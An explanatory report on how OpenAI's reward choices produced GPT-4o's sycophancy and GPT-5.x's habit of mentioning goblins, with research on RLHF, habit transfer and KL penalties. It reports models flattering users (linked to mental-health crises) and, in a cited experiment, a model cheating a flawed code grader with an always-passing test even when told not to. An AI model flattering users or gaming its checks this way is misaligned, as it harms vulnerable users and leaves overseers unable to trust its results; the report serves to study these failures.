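| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

With any one change, the frank answer's reward is still 0.18 higher than the flattering answer's, but with all three, the flattering answer's reward is 0.06 higher. A developer who checks only which answer has the higher reward will approve each change. Measuring the share of flattering answers will reveal the problem before the developer combines the changes, because one change alone triples that share.

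The effects here simply add up. In the real update, better memory and fresher data could also have shifted the balance, although they were not rewards. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) expects memory to make flattery more effective, because the model then knows which answers would flatter a particular user.

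A new component can also weaken the old ones even if it doesn't favour flattery. If a developer keeps the weights adding up to one, a new component with a weight of 0.2 cuts every existing weight by a fifth, so the frank answer's lead falls from 0.30 to 0.24. Training methods that rescale the total reward can have a similar effect.

Testing every combination of three changes takes eight training runs, including one with no changes, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,024. Training the combined model and then retraining it with each change left out in turn needs fewer runs, four for three changes and 11 for ten. In the example, leaving out any one change puts frankness back ahead, but only by 0.06, so the developer would learn that no single change was responsible.

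### Tests that measured approval

OpenAI did test the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version known inside the company as HH stood out among several candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

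None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, discouraged it. The A/B test could not make up for this because it measured whether users liked the answers, which was much the same thing the new reward component measured. If users tended to prefer flattering answers, flattery would raise both the training reward and the test result.

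The people who tried the model by hand came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called releasing it the wrong decision.

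Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version the company had just restored. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases.

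### How much of the flattery comes from rewards

Training on a reward can increase flattery even if the reward scores flattering answers lower on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery grows when flattering answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose users' ratings give every frank answer 0.7, half of the flattering answers 1.0 and the other half 0, so flattering answers average only 0.5. If the starting model flatters in half its answers and beta is 1, the best policy flatters in 48%. At a beta of 0.1, it flatters in 91%, because the 0.3-point advantage of the top-rated flattering answers now matters far more than the zeros. If ratings are the only reward, multiplying their weight by ten has the same effect as cutting beta from 1 to 0.1. A developer who tries a small weight on user ratings and sees no increase in flattery therefore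 can't assume that a larger weight is safe.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that rewards are not the main source of sycophancy. The study tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training for three kinds of sycophancy: giving in to pushback on factual questions, agreeing with a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

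The largest later increase came, unexpectedly, after a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. OLMo 3 scored 79.6% on the opinion test after supervised fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after this final stage. Agreement can evidently increase even when the reward has nothing to do with pleasing users.

These models learned preferences from fixed pairs of answers, so the study does not test what happens when a company rewards thumbs-up ratings from its customers. Its results also fit OpenAI's account fairly well. If a model already tends to flatter before reinforcement learning, the primary reward has to suppress that tendency, and weakening that reward would be enough for the flattery to return.

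### A reward for a nerdy personality

The goblins came from a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave the model extra reward for this style whenever the Nerdy prompt was present.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. A few months later, its employees and users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

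This time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did. Part of the difference came from the prompt, since a request for playful language makes odd metaphors more likely.

To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference or the reward's weight.

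Changing this component's weight would not have fixed it. A lower weight would have reduced the incentive to mention goblins, but also the incentive to be playful, which OpenAI wanted. The comparison that exposed the fault needs only a reward, a set of outputs and a guess about which words to look for, so a developer can run it before training as well as afterwards.

### How the habit left its setting

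The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers written without it. When OpenAI tracked both groups through training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. Mentions can rise this way and still be heavily concentrated under Nerdy, as they were. For example, if the rate triples from 3% to 9% with the prompt and from 0.03% to 0.09% without it, the habit has spread, but most goblins still appear under Nerdy.

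OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from one setting to the other. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change to them that makes a metaphor more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. A reward applied in only one setting does not penalize changes to the model's answers elsewhere.

Reused training data then spread the habit to later models. Some playful answers that earned a high reward mentioned goblins, so goblins became more common in the rollouts. OpenAI used rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model that imitates these examples learns to mention goblins even if no reward favours them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

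Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers mentions a goblin, each new model starts by imitating the previous model's answers, and reinforcement learning then doubles the rate. After three new models, the rate is eight in 1,000. If the developer then removes the reward, the fourth still starts at eight in 1,000 because its examples mention goblins that often. Adding new human writing to the data would lower the rate, but only filtering the goblins out of the examples would eliminate them.

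OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. The reused examples are a likely reason, though OpenAI did not say whether the old reward was also used in training GPT-5.5.

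As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in its instructions for Codex not to mention such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) quotes the rule, which made an exception for creatures that were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Such an instruction takes effect immediately but leaves the learned habit in the model. OpenAI also published a command for Codex users who wanted to remove the rule.

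### Keeping a reward's effects in one setting

OpenAI's evidence for transfer is that two rates rose together in one training process. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the spread experimentally. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models habits such as mentioning goblins, each under a single system prompt, and then tested the models under other prompts.

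When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56% of answers under that prompt and in 39% under others. Prompts that asked for a more unusual character tended to confine the habit better. The researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. This distance correlated with how well a habit stayed confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation across four habits of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

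Earlier training can undo this separation. Models that learned to mention goblins only under particular prompts did so at a rate averaging 63.5 points higher under the training prompt than under others. When models had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the gap after the same training was only 4.8 points. This suggests that reusing goblin-filled answers as ordinary training examples could make the effects of later personality training spread further, though Zhao and colleagues worked with much smaller models and did not use rewards to teach the habit.

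They also tested a remedy, a KL penalty that applies only to the model's answers under its default prompt. The model can then change where the developer wants it to, but is penalized for changing elsewhere. With this penalty, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under the training prompt, but in only 4.5% of answers under other prompts.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader, which a model could fool by writing its own test function that always passed. They trained under a prompt that told the model it was a programmer:

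| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

The model trained with plain GRPO cheated even when instructed not to. Both penalties stopped the cheating. The one limited to the default prompt kept more of the improvement in correct solutions, although accuracy varied by several points between runs. The penalty preserves whatever the starting model does, so it works only if that model doesn't already have the habit. It would not have removed the goblin habit GPT-5.5 had already learned from its examples.

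### OpenAI's promises and its critics

After the flattery incident, OpenAI promised to change how it tests and releases updates:

- **Approval.** It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and could block a launch over personality, deception or reliability even if the measured results looked good.
- **Testing.** It would add sycophancy tests, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to what expert testers notice.
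- **Early access.** In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before its release.
- **Communication.** It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI had also written in its first statement that it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and weighting it could still reward flattery, because a user who enjoys flattery may stay satisfied for a long time.

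Mowshowitz welcomed the explanation but objected that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. He would use the ratings only to assess a finished model. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky, and the entrepreneur Emmett Shear argued that a model trained on users' reactions will learn to manipulate users.

The argument for keeping the ratings is that they provide information that other rewards don't. As OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could use the negative ratings to find faults and leave the positive ones out of the reward, which would answer Lowe's objection. But users also give a thumbs-down to truths they don't like, so negative ratings can push a model towards agreeing with users too.

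Mowshowitz's other main objection was that OpenAI tended to test only for particular failures. A sycophancy test would catch more sycophancy, but not the next unexpected habit. He and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, both wanted tests for everything in the Model Spec. Mowshowitz also proposed letting the expert testers block a launch unless someone could persuade them to approve it. John Pressman, another commentator, argued that OpenAI had published too little for outsiders to tell an ordinary release mistake from a serious failure.

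### What OpenAI did next

The clearest follow-up was OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

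This gave resistance to flattery its own reward component, so it no longer depended entirely on the primary signal. The results are good, but the two models differed in many other ways, and a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on a similar one. The same document shows that OpenAI still learned from users' preferences, because it trained the router, the part of GPT-5 that decides which model answers a request, partly on how often users preferred its responses.

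In October, OpenAI published *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* (2025), an addendum to the system card that compares its default model before and after an update, for which it created new tests. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It had not published a safety report like this for the April update to GPT-4o.

OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and that same month the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone followed in November, half a year after OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

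Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This resembles the promised early testing, although partners with particular uses in mind may not notice what ordinary users would. OpenAI also took recent ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and checked these replies for forbidden content and deception. It used simulated users to test for emotional reliance over long conversations. Replaying real conversations is a good way to find problems that nobody thought to write a prompt for, but an automatic grader still has to be told what to look for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in the results on mental health and self-harm.

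Employees, rather than a formal evaluation, detected GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI says its investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour, which may help with the problem Mowshowitz raised. The goblins were mostly harmless, so releasing the model with an instruction against them was reasonable. That decision does not show what OpenAI would do if it found a more serious habit equally late.

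OpenAI has a better record on announcing updates. When it made GPT-5.5 Instant "more fun to talk to" in June 2026, it explained the change in its release notes (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*). In August it published a separate system card for new versions of ChatGPT's models, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and labelled the models by month so that readers could tell them from the July versions still in use elsewhere.
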